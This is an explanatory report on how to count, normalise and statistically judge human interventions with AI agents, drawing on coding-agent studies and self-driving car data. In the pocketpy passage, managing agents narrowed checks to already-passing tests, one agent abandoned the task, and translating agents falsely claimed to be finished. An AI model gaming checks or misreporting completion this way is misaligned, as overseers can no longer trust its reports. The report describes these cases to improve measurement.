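| Human corrections of a misbehaving agent | 6 | 49 hours |
| All requests that reached a person | 29 | 10 hours |
| The same, plus the four quick fixes | 33 | 9 hours |
| All requests, whoever answered | 125 | 2.3 hours |

The delegator handled routine matters such as badly formatted output, temporary connection errors and requests to reset a limit on the number of rounds. People sometimes handled similar matters. In one of the 29 interventions, the researcher told the managing agent to ignore the limit on rounds as long as it was making progress. A developer could therefore lower the number of human interventions by letting the delegator answer more requests, whether or not its answers were good.

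Reboot also has agents that run the tests and review the code. They send work back when a translating agent wrongly claims to have finished. Wang and colleagues don't count these early stops as interventions.

An automated check can catch an error in a paper's central claim. The draft paper from *MatHarness* claimed that the shape of a copper surface determines whether formate, one of the molecules in the reaction, draws zinc to the surface or drives it away. An AI auditor found that the two cases behind this claim differed not only in shape but also in how densely formate covered the surface. New calculations overturned the claim. The list of human interventions records this episode only as two approvals, one to redirect computing time and one to accept the revised conclusions.

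Whether automated stops should count as interventions depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that wants to know how many people it needs can treat Reboot, including its delegator, as a single system and count only the 29 requests that reached a person. Anyone judging the translating agents should also look at the automated stops, because an agent that falsely claims to have finished has failed, whether a person or a program notices. Some automated stops will be false alarms, as some human ones are. Reports should include both numbers and label them separately.

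An answer from a second AI is also no guarantee that the problem has gone away. Wang and colleagues found this out with pocketpy, a version of Python and the largest of their six programs. Reboot normally translates a stripped-down version of a program first and then restores its features in stages. As an experiment, they had it translate pocketpy in one go:

- In the first attempt, the managing agent declared the task too complex and gave up. The translation passed 11 of 83 tests, and there were no human interventions.
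- For the second attempt, the researchers removed the option of giving up. The managing agent then told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. A fresh managing agent, which was there to double-check the result, did the same. The translation passed 50 of 83 tests, with two human interventions.

The normal, staged translation of pocketpy passed all 83 tests and took 11 human interventions. Ranking the three runs by intervention rate alone would probably put one of the failed runs first. All of Reboot's agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the managers and checkers may well have shared weaknesses with the agents they supervised.

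### Counting everything or only faults

The case for a broad count is that an interruption takes the person's time no matter who is to blame. The librarian spent two minutes answering a sensible question about lost books, and a manager deciding how many agents she can supervise needs to account for that time. A broad count also avoids arguments about fault.

The main weakness of counting interventions is that it treats different kinds as equal. A one-minute restart counts the same as 15 minutes of spelling corrections, and an agent that asks a good question looks worse than one that guesses and happens to be right. Reporting minutes as well as events helps with the first problem. At five minutes each, the 29 interventions on Reboot took less than two and a half hours of human time, under 1% of the running time. That figure still leaves out the time spent writing roughly 30 instruction files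 beforehand, and a similar figure for the web agent would leave out all the time a person spent watching it.

A narrow count, which includes only corrections of an agent's faults, suits a comparison of two agents' reliability because it leaves out the times users changed their minds. But someone has to decide what counts as a fault, and that is often the agent's developer. One of the ten task clarifications in Reboot's record told the managing agent that a translation succeeds only if it passes every test. This could have filled a gap in the instructions or corrected an agent that was settling for partial work. If all ten clarifications really corrected faults, the number of corrected faults would rise from 6 to 16.

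Counting only faults also flatters an agent that asks permission for everything, since its supervisor catches most mistakes before they happen.

Neither count includes faults that were missed. All six translations passed every test available to Reboot, but they passed between 62% and 92% of the hidden tests. In this small group, the number of interventions was a poor guide to quality. The best translation, of the language Wren, took eight interventions, and the worst took 11. Two others took one intervention each and passed 79% of the hidden tests.

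Publishing a description of each intervention avoids some of these difficulties. Fei and colleagues describe all 16 of their interventions and Safdar and Saadeldin all nine, so a reader who thinks that approvals or opening briefs shouldn't count can subtract them. This works for one long project with a short list of interventions, but a company with millions of sessions has to choose a definition and use software to classify events.

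## Per task, per turn or per hour: choosing the unit of exposure

Two people who agree on what counts as an intervention can still rank the same agents in opposite orders, because they divide by different things. Suppose a company tries out two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 | 10 |
| Running time | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Interventions | 6 | 4 |
| Interventions per task | 0.2 | 0.4 |
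| Interventions per hour | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Agent A needs half as much help per task as agent B, but B needs a third as much per hour as A. A's tasks took 20 minutes on average and B's took two hours, and these figures don't explain the difference. If B's tasks were much bigger, one intervention every five hours is a good result. If the tasks were similar, B is slow, and the extra time lowers its hourly intervention rate without making it more independent.

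### Tasks, sessions and turns

A rate per task is easy to understand, and it stays the same when a faster model does the same work with the same help. It suits a manager who wants to know how many jobs will need her attention. But tasks have no standard size, and can range from fixing a typo to rebuilding a payroll system. A team that splits each project into ten tickets can cut its rate to a tenth without making the agent more reliable.

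An agent can also avoid interventions by giving up. Reboot's abandoned first attempt to translate pocketpy in one go counts as one task with no interventions, unless the rate includes only completed tasks.

The length of a session depends on the user's habits. Someone who keeps one session open all week will intervene more often per session than a colleague who starts a new one every morning, even if they use the same agent for the same work. The fall in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff could therefore reflect better agents, shorter sessions or both.

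A *turn* ends whenever the agent stops, so an agent that stops often has more turns and can have a lower interruption rate per turn. Suppose one agent works for 40 minutes until its supervisor interrupts it, which is one interruption in one turn. Another agent stops every five minutes to ask whether to carry on, and the supervisor interrupts it in the eighth turn. The second agent's rate is one-eighth of the first's, even though the supervisor also had to answer seven questions.

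### Tool calls and decisions

*Tool calls* are easy to count because software can log every one. The chemistry agent in *MatHarness* averaged one intervention every 855 calls. That figure may overstate its reliability, since a call can be as minor as opening a file. An agent stuck in a loop adds to its exposure each time it rereads the same page, while an agent that writes one script to carry out fifty steps may need only a call or two. The unit makes most sense for approval prompts, because each call could trigger a request for permission.

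*Molecular LLM Agents* avoids trivial steps by counting only *consequential decisions*, such as which molecule to pursue, which plan to follow or when to stop. Its formula for the ratio of mandatory human gates to these decisions is

R_H = N_gate ÷ N_decision

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary workflow cannot continue without a person. AutoLabs, a system that writes procedures for laboratory hardware, has such a gate because a person must verify each procedure before the hardware runs it. If a workflow has ten consequential decisions and two need a signature, R_H is 0.2.

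Monitoring, later inspection and emergency stops don't count as gates. An agent would therefore score zero if nobody had to approve its steps in advance, even if chemists had to stop it three times a day to prevent a fire. R_H measures how much authority a laboratory has given an agent, and is of little use for judging how well the agent uses it.

Operators can also change the ratio without changing the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that approval gates are settings in the software around the model, adjustable for each task and tool. An operator might require approval before every consequential action, or let the agent run until it reaches a warning sign such as an irreversible step. Switching from the first setting to the second would lower R_H. The denominator also depends on how decisions are counted, since choosing a solvent and a temperature could be one decision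 or two.

### Hours, kilometers and rides

The amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. If a faster model completes agent A's 30 tasks in five hours and still needs six interventions, the hourly rate doubles to 1.2, although the agent needs no more help than before. Parallel work causes a similar problem. An agent that divides a job among four sub-agents for an hour has worked for one hour by the clock, or for four if the company adds up their running times. Two interventions give a rate of 2 per hour in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The company also has to exclude time the agent spends waiting for an answer, or a question left unanswered overnight will lower the agent's rate.

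Researchers at the Technical University of Munich published several rates for the same drives. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, put a converted Volkswagen van with open-source driving software on a suburban route for four days in September 2025. They counted any unplanned takeover in which a safety driver or remote operator changed how the van moved. This included rescuing it when it got stuck behind parked cars. There were 30 takeovers:

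| Unit | Exposure | Disengagements per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometer | 236 km | 0.127 |
| Hour of autonomous driving | 378 minutes | 4.76 |
| Ride | 26 rides | 1.15 |

The takeovers happened mostly at low speeds, near stationary objects and traffic lights. An extra hour on the highway at 90 kilometers per hour, with no takeovers, would have cut the rate per kilometer by 28% but the rate per hour by only 14%. A rate per kilometer therefore favors a test program that includes a lot of fast, easy road. Counting by ride has the same weakness as counting by task, because three of the 26 rides ended early but still count as whole rides.

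A reviewer who went through the recordings judged six of the 30 takeovers unnecessary. Leaving them out lowers all three rates by a fifth, so it doesn't favor one unit over another.

The van's record looks best when measured per traffic light. It passed 312 of 316 lights without a takeover, a success rate of 98.7%. But it met about 12 lights per ride, so it still needed a takeover at a light roughly every six or seven rides. An agent's intervention rate per decision can look tiny for the same reason, when a single job contains hundreds of decisions.

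The choice between distance and time also changes how much two vehicles' intervention rates appear to differ. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, tested a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the University of California, San Diego, campus. It averaged 380 meters or 106 seconds between interventions. It needed help about 21 times as often per kilometer as the Munich van, but only about seven times as often per hour, because it drove at roughly a third of the speed. The routes were too different for either ratio to show which vehicle had the better software.

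### Hours of equivalent human work

An agent's speed doesn't affect its intervention rate if exposure is measured as the time a skilled person would have needed for the same work. Suppose a person would take 30 minutes for each of agent A's 30 tasks and five hours for each of agent B's 10 tasks. If A needed 6 interventions for its 15 hours of human work and B needed 4 for its 50 hours, their rates are 0.4 and 0.08 per hour. If B's tasks would also take a person only 30 minutes each, B's rate would be 0.8, and A would have the lower rate.

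The best-known use of this unit is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR gets most of its task lengths by paying professionals to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on METR's November 2026 update, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so such a task usually takes them less than a week.

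Hours of agent running time are easy to confuse with hours of work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a researcher put in. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, presented this as three days of work by agents for every one by researchers. But the figure is running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

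Human time is also hard to estimate for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns that the times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would shift an intervention rate per human hour by the same factor. METR's professionals are also new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

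A more awkward problem is that a task's difficulty for an AI doesn't rise in proportion to the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. A half-hour task therefore adds 15 times as much exposure as a two-minute task for little extra difficulty, so a company could lower its intervention rate by choosing many half-hour tasks.

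Adding up hours also hides how long each task was. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on one another. An agent that solves forty of them without help has shown much less than one that spends the equivalent of forty hours debugging a single system, where each repair may expose another fault.

One solution is to report separate rates for tasks of different lengths. OpenAI did this for its researchers' work, and eWeek reports that more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. However, this measure counts a task with one quick clarification the same as a task with ten rescues.

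### Human minutes per agent-hour

None of these denominators corrects for the size of the interventions themselves. Suppose one agent needs forty approvals of one second each over a working day, and another needs a single rescue that takes half an hour. The first has forty times as many interventions, but the second takes 45 times as much human time. A manager can compare them with

human minutes per agent-hour = minutes people spend on the agent ÷ hours the agent runs

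If both agents run for ten hours, the first needs 0.07 human minutes per agent-hour and the second needs 3. The librarian who moved her catalog spent 36 minutes on two hours of agent work, or 18 minutes per agent-hour.

Weighting interventions by how long they take is imperfect. Forty interruptions can ruin a person's concentration for an afternoon even if they take less than a minute in total, and someone who approves a request in one second has probably not read it.

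The result also depends on whether time spent monitoring is counted. On the San Diego mail vehicle, the safety driver took over for an average of 12.5 seconds after every 106 seconds of autonomous driving, or about 7 minutes of human driving per autonomous hour. But the driver had to watch the road for the whole hour, and a colleague sat alongside taking notes and monitoring the system, so counting both people's attention gives 120 minutes. The Munich van needed a safety driver, a software operator and a remote operator, which gives 180 minutes on the same basis.

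METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses human time without counting interventions. The pilot study randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active time to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Claude Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. This method also includes the time people spend planning and writing instructions. But everyone has to do the same task, so the method can't measure everyday work.

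### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers faced this question two decades ago. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed measuring a robot's *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their colleague Jacob Crandall helped develop ways to measure neglect time, which showed that it depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its abilities. For example, a robot that can cross an empty room alone may soon get stuck in a cluttered one.

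*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can serve at once. If *interaction time* is how long the person needs to get a robot going again, then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a coding agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of its supervisor's time. Each agent occupies the supervisor for four minutes of a 24-minute cycle, so one supervisor can serve six agents.

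Six is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need her one after another. Sometimes two will stop at the same time, and one will have to wait. She also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes another four minutes every time, interaction time doubles and the fan-out drops to 3.5, or three whole agents.

Time between interventions is a poor substitute for neglect time when someone is watching. With the mail vehicle's 106 seconds between interventions and 12.5 seconds per intervention, the formula gives a fan-out of more than nine. But nobody could safely supervise nine such vehicles, because the driver knew when to step in only by watching that one. A coding agent that stops by itself and waits for an answer is easier to supervise alongside others, since a delay usually only slows the work. An agent that carries on after a mistake has to be checked, and its neglect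 time is shorter than the time between interventions in its log.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. According to Gear Live (2026), a growing share of them run four or more at once. At 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight human hours, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend about 19 minutes on each agent-hour. These figures show how many agents people run, which can be more than they can supervise properly. A supervisor with too many agents will miss some of their faults, so her intervention rate per agent-hour will fall.

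## How much evidence a low rate needs

As an agent improves, its intervention rate becomes harder to measure because there are fewer interventions to count. Suppose an agent works for 200 hours and its supervisor steps in four times, or once per 50 hours. In another 200 hours of the same work, she might well step in twice or six times, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe this kind of chance variation with the *Poisson model*. It assumes that interventions are independent of one another and happen at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour and the exposure is T hours, the expected number of interventions is λT, and the probability of exactly k interventions is

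P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k ÷ k!

The best estimate of λ is the intervention rate itself, k ÷ T. The model can also be used to find which other rates could plausibly have produced the same count. The chance of seeing four or fewer interventions would be 2.5% if the expected number were 10.2, and the chance of seeing four or more would be 2.5% if it were 1.1. Given four interventions, the 95% interval for the expected number therefore runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. Over 200 hours, that is between one intervention per 184 hours and one per 20.

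The interval narrows slowly as interventions accumulate. With 16 interventions, its upper end is still nearly three times its lower end, and with 100 it is one and a half times. Few published counts for long-running agents come close to 100. The six corrections of misbehaving agents in Reboot, which translates C programs into Rust, average one per 49 hours, but the interval runs from one per 22 hours to one per 132 hours.

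### What a spotless record proves

With no interventions at all, k ÷ T gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The model gives a more useful answer. The chance of a spotless record is e^(−λT), and this drops to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with 95% confidence,

rate ≤ 3 ÷ T

By the *rule of three*, an agent that has run for 100 hours without an intervention could still have a true rate as high as 0.03 per hour, or one every 33 hours. A company that wants to show that its agent needs help less than once per 1,000 hours has to run it for 3,000 hours without an intervention. The rule also applies to tasks, so an agent that completes 30 in a row without help could still need help on one in ten.

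The rule limits only how often the supervisor steps in, not how many faults she misses.

### Telling two agents apart

A comparison takes more data than a single estimate, because chance affects both agents' counts. Suppose one agent really needs 0.2 interventions per hour and another needs 0.1. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80% *power*) with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when the agents are equal. The approximate exposure for each agent is

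hours = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. This comes to 7.85 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 235 hours each, in which the team should expect about 47 interventions on one agent and 24 on the other.

That estimate is for detecting a twofold difference, between 0.2 and 0.1 interventions per hour. If the second agent needed 0.18 instead of 0.1, the team would have to run each agent for about 7,500 hours. A company with thousands of users can collect that much data in a day, but a small team trying out two coding agents for a week will miss most differences of this size.

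### When interventions come in bursts

All these figures assume that interventions are independent. In practice, an agent that misreads an instruction may need four corrections within half an hour and none for the rest of the day. Because those four corrections share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

An analyst can detect clustering by counting interventions over many equal stretches of work and comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. Under the Poisson model the two are equal. If interventions always arrived in fours, the variance would be four times the mean. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so it would double. To restore the original width, the team would need four times the exposure, or about 940 hours per agent instead of 235 in the comparison above.

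Bursts widen the interval even more when the count is small. If the four interventions in 200 hours were a single burst, the interval would run from one intervention per 9 hours to one per 2,000, which is too wide to be useful. With bursts of that size, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03 bursts per hour after 100 hours with no interventions, or 0.12 interventions per hour.

California's disengagement reports show how much this matters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a trend to four companies' monthly figures from December 2017 to November 2019:

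| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Variance ÷ mean | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% |

The plain Poisson model gives weak evidence that Waymo's rate declined. When the errors are widened to allow for clustering, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain after this correction, as does Waymo's earlier improvement, when its rate halved between 2017 and 2018.

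Nobody has published comparable figures for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say the field still lacks a repository that records agents' failures together with their exposure. Failures probably cluster more for agents than for cars, since one bad plan can cause errors throughout a session.

### Rare harms

Interventions are frequent compared with the harms that people ultimately worry about. The standard illustration comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers, and did the calculation for deaths, injuries and crashes:

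| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

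The 275 million miles also come from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also estimate that showing a 20% reduction in the death rate would take 5 billion miles, but a test of that length has only an even chance of detecting the reduction. Showing a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles.

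These figures are, if anything, too low, because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known and constant. That rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

Autonomous vehicles have since driven enough miles to estimate their crash and injury rates. Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California would be enough to estimate a crash rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, but they are less than a quarter of the miles needed to answer the simplest question about deaths.

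### Using interventions as a substitute

Counting interventions instead of deaths is appealing because it takes far fewer miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes 96 events, whatever the event is. At Waymo's rate of 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, its cars produced 96 disengagements in about 1.2 million miles, though allowing for clustering doubles the miles needed. Estimating the rate of deaths with the same precision takes 8.8 billion miles.

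The substitution works only if interventions and harms rise and fall together. Suppose a coding agent needs 100 interventions in 1,000 hours, 98 for bad formatting and two for attempts to delete something important. An update halves the formatting errors and doubles the deletion attempts. Interventions drop from 100 to 53, but the agent is more dangerous. By the formula above, a team would need about 540 hours with each version to detect the overall drop, but nearly 12,000 hours with each to detect the rise in deletion attempts.

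Disengagements and crashes overlap only partly in California's records. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of data from 2014 to 2016 in which 23% of crashes involved a disengagement and 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) reports that about 35% of crashes in autonomous mode involved a disengagement. Matching the two sets of records takes some judgment, because some disengagements described in crash reports are missing from the disengagement reports.

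Either way, most crashes happened without a disengagement. Many of these were probably not the car's fault. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, list the first twelve accidents in the California trials, and the self-driving car was to blame for one. Typically another driver rear-ended the self-driving car, often while it was stopped. A test driver can do little to prevent that kind of crash, so disengagements could hardly predict it.

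Dixit and colleagues also found that accidents correlated strongly with miles driven (0.73 by month and 0.98 for running totals). The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because running totals can only go up, so two of them will nearly always correlate. Neither correlation is evidence about whether disengagements predict accidents, since more driving brings more accidents either way.

In *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 talk published by the statistical software maker JMP, a Virginia Tech doctoral student plotted Waymo's monthly collisions per mile against its disengagements per mile. Months with higher disengagement rates tended to have higher collision rates. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, with a wide spread around the fitted line.

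This is some evidence for the substitute, though it covers one company, and the correlation could have other explanations. A month on harder streets would push up both rates, even if the software stayed the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a disengagement rate can also fall because drivers come to trust a car that hasn't improved. There is no reason to expect fewer crashes in that case. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) cites an analysis of California's data up to 2019 by Sinha and colleagues, who warned that fewer automated disengagements do not necessarily mean better safety.

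A company can strengthen the link by counting only the interventions that prevented harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses takeover simulations to do this over 6.1 million miles, counting simulated contacts alongside real ones. Counting only these interventions leaves fewer events, so the intervals widen again. A company could do the same for a coding agent by running each refused command in a copy of the system and checking what it destroyed.

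### Unfinished gaps

People who measure time between interventions often make the simpler mistake of averaging only the gaps that ended in an intervention. Suppose a team runs an agent in five sessions of up to ten hours and ends a session at the first intervention. Two sessions end that way, after three hours and five hours, and the other three run the full ten hours without an intervention. The average of the two completed gaps is four hours, which makes the agent look far worse than it is because it leaves out three gaps of at least ten hours that hadn't ended when the team stopped watching.

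Statisticians call such gaps *censored*. If the rate is constant, dividing all 38 hours by the two interventions corrects for this and gives 19 hours per intervention. Counting the end of every session as an intervention would give 7.6 hours, which is also wrong.

The same problem arises with test cars, which enter and leave service at different times. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, handled it with a *recurrent-event model*, a type of model for events that can happen to the same machine again and again. They used the same four companies and two years as Pan and colleagues, but followed each car separately. On any given day,

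expected disengagements for a car = baseline rate on that day × miles driven that day

The model counts a car only in the months it was on the road, and it includes the miles of cars that never disengaged. It allows the baseline rate to change over time, so it can be used to check whether a company's cars are improving.

By this method, Waymo's rate fell from near 0.1 per 1,000 miles to around 0.05 over the two years, and Cruise's from 0.2 to around 0.05. Pan and colleagues, with the same 224 Waymo disengagements, could not rule out that nothing had changed. The estimates themselves are not far apart, since a fall of 2.1% a month adds up to 40% over two years. The disagreement is about how much confidence 224 clustered events can support, and the more cautious reading seems right. (Yili Hong is an author of both papers.)

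Pony AI's disengagement rate fell more strikingly, from 10 per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. But every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars driving only about ten miles a day, so the high starting rate is very uncertain. The company's cars surely improved, but the hundredfold factor is too unreliable to quote.

### Forecasting improvement

*Reliability-growth models* go further and try to predict the next failure. Engineers developed them for ordinary software, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains the idea. A program contains a number of faults, each of which causes failures at random. When one causes a failure, programmers try to fix it, and the program goes back into use until another fault appears. The gaps between failures should get longer, and the model extends that trend. One common version, the Musa–Okumoto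 model, has the form

rate at time t = a ÷ (1 + b × t)

where a is the starting rate and b measures how quickly repairs reduce it. When Hong and colleagues fitted this to Zoox's cars, b came out at zero, which means a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles and no sign of growth in two years.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report that these forecasting models extended the trend well when fitted to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and corrected for their past errors. They recommend the models for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A falling trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. If the version now on the road is much worse than the last one, the forecast stays the same until the next failure.

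### Old evidence about new software

Every update therefore raises the question of how much the old exposure still counts as evidence. Zhao and colleagues answered it for fatal crashes with a method that starts from the developer's beliefs before road testing and assumes the worst about everything those beliefs leave open.

Suppose a developer starts out 90% confident that its car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, well-checked backup system can always stop the car. It then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

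Now the developer updates the software after those 69 million miles. The number of further miles without a death depends on how sure it is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the update did no harm | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed, which looks absurd. It is so high because the developer's strong initial belief was about the old version. The developer has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse, and the method assigns the remaining 20% to the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one isn't. Someone with good independent grounds for trusting the new version would need fewer miles. But the example shows that a small doubt about an update can offset a large safety record.

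Changes to AI agents are harder to track than changes to cars. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence can expire when the model, the tools or the documents an agent draws on change, and that developers should retest whatever a change affects. This limits how low a rate anyone can demonstrate for an agent in daily use. A team that logs 200 agent-hours between updates and sees no interventions can show a rate below 0.015 per hour for that version, or one per 67 hours. To claim a lower rate, the team has to pool data from several versions, and it then needs other evidence that the updates did no harm, such as results from rerunning a fixed set of old tasks after each one.

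## Rates reported from coding agents in everyday use

Two large data sets record how often programmers step in while a coding agent does their everyday work. Anthropic analyzed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. *SWE-chat*, assembled at Stanford University, contains almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, the latest from September 2026. People interrupt fewer than one turn in ten in both data sets, but how often the agent stops to ask a question differs between them.

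### What Anthropic measured

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers can't read the transcripts, so Claude classifies them by how complex the task was and why the work stopped. The researchers check Claude's labels against internal data where they can.

People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also more often let it work without asking permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

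The people who trust the agent most also interrupt it most, which Anthropic attributes to a difference in how they supervise. New users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so new users start out with close control whether or not they would have chosen it.

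Longer turns could also explain the rise, since they give people more time to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude typically took five actions after a message from a novice and 12 after a message from an expert. If the turns of new and experienced users differed in the same way, experienced users would interrupt less often for the same amount of work, once per 133 actions compared with once per 100 for new users. This is only an illustration, because the novices and experts in that analysis differ in their knowledge of the task, not in how long they have used Claude Code.

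Either way, the increase from 5% to 9% is a difference between users and doesn't mean that the agent got worse. A company's overall interruption rate can therefore rise as its customers gain experience and fall when many new ones arrive. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so this effect could be large.

### Why the work stops

Anthropic also had Claude examine 500,000 completed turns to find out why it had stopped by itself. These were the most common reasons:

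| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A more capable model might stop just as often for some of these reasons. For example, it would still need a password that the user had forgotten to supply. When people interrupted Claude, by contrast, they most often did so to supply missing context or corrections.

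In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These figures are shares of developers rather than of interventions, but they suggest that people mostly step in to steer the work and less often to prevent damage. Of the developers surveyed, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

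Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often as complexity increased, but this rate rose more slowly. Anthropic concludes that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures.

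The pattern reverses in Anthropic's data on individual tool calls by agents its customers built. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was.

### What SWE-chat adds

The developers in *SWE-chat* use a tool from Entire.io that saves each session with the resulting code and works out which lines the agent wrote. The data comes from 589 users and 707 code repositories. To make their figures comparable with Anthropic's, the researchers calculated these rates from the Claude Code sessions alone:

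| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stops to ask a question | about 3% |
| The user interrupts | 4.5% |
| The user pushes back afterwards | about 46% |
| The user interrupts or pushes back | about 50% |

In about one in seven interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning and ask to begin the work, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. These users stopped the agent before it had changed any code. Interrupting at that point wastes little work and is closer to turning down a proposal than to rescuing a failing job.

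The pushback figure is less certain than the interruption figure because a language model had to identify pushback from the conversation. Its labels matched those of human experts on 79 of 100 test messages. A measured rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 25% if all the mistakes were false alarms, or 67% if all were misses, though the mistakes probably partly cancel out. Even a perfect count would include cases where the agent was not at fault, because the researchers' definition of pushback includes users changing their requirements.

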